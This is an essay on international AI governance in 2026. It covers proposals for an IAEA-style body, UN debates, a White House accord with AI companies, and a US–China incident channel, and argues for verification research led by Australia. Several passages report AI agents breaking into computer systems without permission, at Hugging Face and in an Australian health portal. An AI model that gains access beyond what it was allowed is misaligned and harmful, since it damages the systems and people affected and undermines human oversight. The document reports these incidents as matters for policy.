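The idea of an IAEA for AI returned to the news in 2026, this time after frightening incidents. In July, the month of the Hugging Face intrusion, the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* called for restraint. In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay in favour of deliberately pacing the most advanced AI, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly supported it.

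Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre and Finnish President Alexander Stubb then proposed an international body to oversee AI development. According to Anews, Støre said they were responding to the concerns of people at AI companies and compared the body to the IAEA. The two leaders wanted companies to test models before deployment and submit to independent audits, and they wanted governments to agree on common standards and jointly report serious incidents. They also asked UN members to work towards an institution that would set standards, "facilitate verification" and bring countries together when AI systems passed certain capability thresholds.

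This was more than most political leaders had asked for in 2023, when Sunak and Guterres named the IAEA without explaining how anyone would check compliance. However, an institution that facilitates verification may only help countries check one another, and need not have its own inspectors. Basing the threshold on capability also brings back a problem with OpenAI's 2023 plan, because nobody can measure a model's capability without access to the model.

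The leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission also called for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body, in a statement published by the Dutch government. Stanciuc (2026) reported this on 22 September in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.

The same day, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI. According to Arab News, he said the country was well ahead of China and would stay ahead, and that his government would watch the technology through the Department of Justice.

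The Security Council discussed AI the next day, with the French foreign minister in the chair. According to Hürriyet Daily News (2026), Amodei asked for agreements against using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, stronger systems of evaluation and verification, and international reporting of serious incidents. Altman was less specific, telling the Council that decisions about AI "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", and that countries that compete and dislike each other had cooperated before when faced with a powerful new technology.

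| Speaker | Position in September 2026 | On checking compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Støre and Stubb | A new international institution | It would help with verification |
| Amodei | Agreements, testing standards and incident reports | Stronger verification systems |
| Altman | International cooperation, led by accountable governments | Nothing reported |
| Michael Kratsios, for the United States | No global regulator, but national institutions that share best practice | Nothing reported |
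| Fu Cong, for China | Stronger regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation | Nothing reported |

The head of a leading AI company told the Security Council that the world needed better verification, which was a change. But Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, spoke for the United States, which has a veto on the Council and opposed any global regulator.

China's position is less clear. Fu asked the Council for stronger rules, and Xi Jinping has urged the UN to take a leading role in regulating AI. At a forum in Hong Kong, however, senior Chinese specialists rejected the American executives' call to slow down, according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, which relayed a report in the South China Morning Post in early December. Gao Wen, a member of a national advisory committee on AI, said "development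 is paramount". He wanted limits only on systems that could go beyond their design or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who runs a state-backed institute for AI strategy, said evidence and market forces should set the pace, and he distrusted powerful people with vested interests.

Amodei and Altman had both written that their companies had slowed development in recent months, and Altman said OpenAI had lost a real competitive advantage as a result. Nobody in Beijing could check either statement. Chinese companies would be taking a risk by believing them and would carry on as before if they didn't, so a voluntary slowdown by American companies gives their rivals little reason to follow.

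On 1 December, European ministers again took up the idea of an international agreement. Hungary's technology minister wanted the EU to initiate one and to place outside evaluators in the laboratories that develop advanced models, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*. The evaluators would be closer to the development work than today's testers are, but the EU would have to persuade the American and Chinese governments to admit them.

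Guterres, the most persistent supporter of international oversight, leaves office at the end of 2026 after ten years. In *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) treat the choice of his successor as critical for AI governance. A new Secretary-General could keep the subject on the agenda but, as Guterres said in 2023, only the member states can create an agency.

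### The White House accord

The Trump administration preferred a voluntary agreement with American companies. At the end of September, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which now owns Musk's AI company, signed an accord with the White House on internal controls and outside audits.

On 3 December officials met the companies to set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December each company was to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and announce a process to keep the models from entering computer systems "in unexpected ways". Minimum standards for these controls were due by 31 January 2027, and the companies would aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date.

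An auditor working inside a company could see far more than a safety institute that receives a finished model, but each company chooses and pays its own auditor. The accord may also leave records and practices that a later treaty could use. In 2023, OpenAI had suggested starting with voluntary measures. However, the dates and duties the White House announced in December include no limit on training and no role for a foreign government, so China cannot rely on the accord.

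### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China held their first formal talks on AI under Trump in September 2026, as part of a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the talks. When Xi visited Washington later that month, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents.

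Neither leader presented this as a step towards limits on AI. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. After Xi left, Trump told reporters that the United States was at least a year ahead. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *China, US agree to establish AI safety channel* (2026).

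That remark describes the main political obstacle to verification quite well. Inspections would show China how American companies work, and a government that believes it is ahead expects to lose more from that than it learns. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He added that the summit's modest results might already be near the most the relationship could allow.

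The incident channel needs less trust than inspections, because each government would decide for itself what to report. It still needs rules. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would tell the other. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.)

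Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would first need to oblige its own companies to report serious incidents to the government. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other and employ technical staff to run the channel. Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent that got into computers in either country without permission, as OpenAI's agents had at Hugging Face and in an Australian government health portal. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

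A warning system like this could keep the United States or China from mistaking an accident for an attack. Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that such a mistake could happen because the two countries have no shared criteria for when to give notice or how to respond, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

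After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, states agreed within months on a convention requiring them to report nuclear accidents that could affect other countries. Swedish monitors had detected the radiation before the Soviet Union admitted the accident, which showed governments that they could not hide such an accident for long. An AI agent that breaks into foreign computers may also leave traces there. But an accident that stays inside a laboratory, or a training run that breaks an agreement, gives other countries nothing comparable to detect, so a government could choose not to report it.

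### What the November meetings settled

On 10 November Bessent said the United States expected to exchange best practices with China on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Nine days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the APEC summit of Pacific economies. Trump said afterwards that it would be positive to have at least minimal safeguards. When asked what they would be, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*, a report by the Czech site iDNES.cz.

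Bessent made the most definite claim. He told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in all military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. According to VOA, no written statement from the talks included this. The Chinese foreign ministry said only that the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, and did not mention limits on weapons, according to *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* in another Czech outlet, Centrum.cz.

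The two governments' accounts differ on several points:

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | Super Intelligence Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| Incidents | A direct channel for prompt warnings | A channel, with few details |
| Tests before release | On the agenda, according to Bessent | Not in the public summary |
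| Military decisions | Humans always involved, according to Bessent | AI under human control, with no military limits named |

Joe Biden and Xi had made a narrower agreement in November 2024, that humans would keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers many more operations, which makes it harder to define. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Autonomous weapons have long posed this difficulty, and UN negotiators have not solved it either. Guterres had wanted a binding treaty on such weapons by 2026, but Goldberg describes a recent setback in the talks.

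Trump and Xi also met Russian President Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen to discuss nuclear risks. The three reached modest agreements on other subjects, such as UN reform, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks*. New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, had expired in February without a replacement, so the closest precedent for inspections between AI rivals was no longer in force.

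It is unclear what happened to the dialogue after Shenzhen. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, an article on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, reported that the two sides had confirmed a second round for 27 November. In early December, the South China Morning Post still described the status of the dialogue and the incident channel as unclear, and noted that Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI at the APEC summit. At the Hong Kong forum, Gong Ke urged the governments to put the channel into practice by agreeing on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report.

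### A role for countries without leading AI companies

If the two leading powers are unwilling to build a verification system, other countries could prepare one. *AI needs trust*, published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, a few days after the Security Council session, proposes that Australia pay for the research.

The article argues that a country with leading AI companies would make a poor inspector because it might be lenient with its own companies or use an inspection to learn a rival's methods. Australia has no frontier AI companies to protect and could do little with stolen secrets. The article accepts that China would not regard an American ally as neutral, so it proposes that Australia contribute to a multilateral body rather than act as the sole inspector.

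Australia has played a part like this before. In 1996, talks on a nuclear test ban were stuck because any one country could block the text. Australia took the draft to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it. Australia now hosts 21 of the monitoring stations that detect nuclear explosions, the third most of any country. The stations work even though the test ban has never come into force, so the example also shows that technical preparation can get far ahead of political agreement.

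Australia already has much of what a research programme would need, but in separate organisations. The Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office oversees the country's nuclear and chemical obligations and develops new verification techniques with universities. In late 2025 the government announced an AI Safety Institute with A$29.9 million over four years. The institute has contacts with the leading companies but no task related to verification. The article proposes that the two bodies plan a programme together and open it to universities, start-ups and data-centre operators.

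The country also has 160 data centres, with 90 more in development, where researchers could test equipment under real conditions. The article suggests power monitoring as one project. Operators could voluntarily let researchers fit meters, and companies could design new buildings with room for the meters.

This would help fill a gap in the 2026 experiments, none of which had measurements from a large working site. Australian data centres may not run training jobs as large as those a treaty would limit, so researchers would probably have to ask a company to run one. The researchers would not need the United States and China to agree on anything first.
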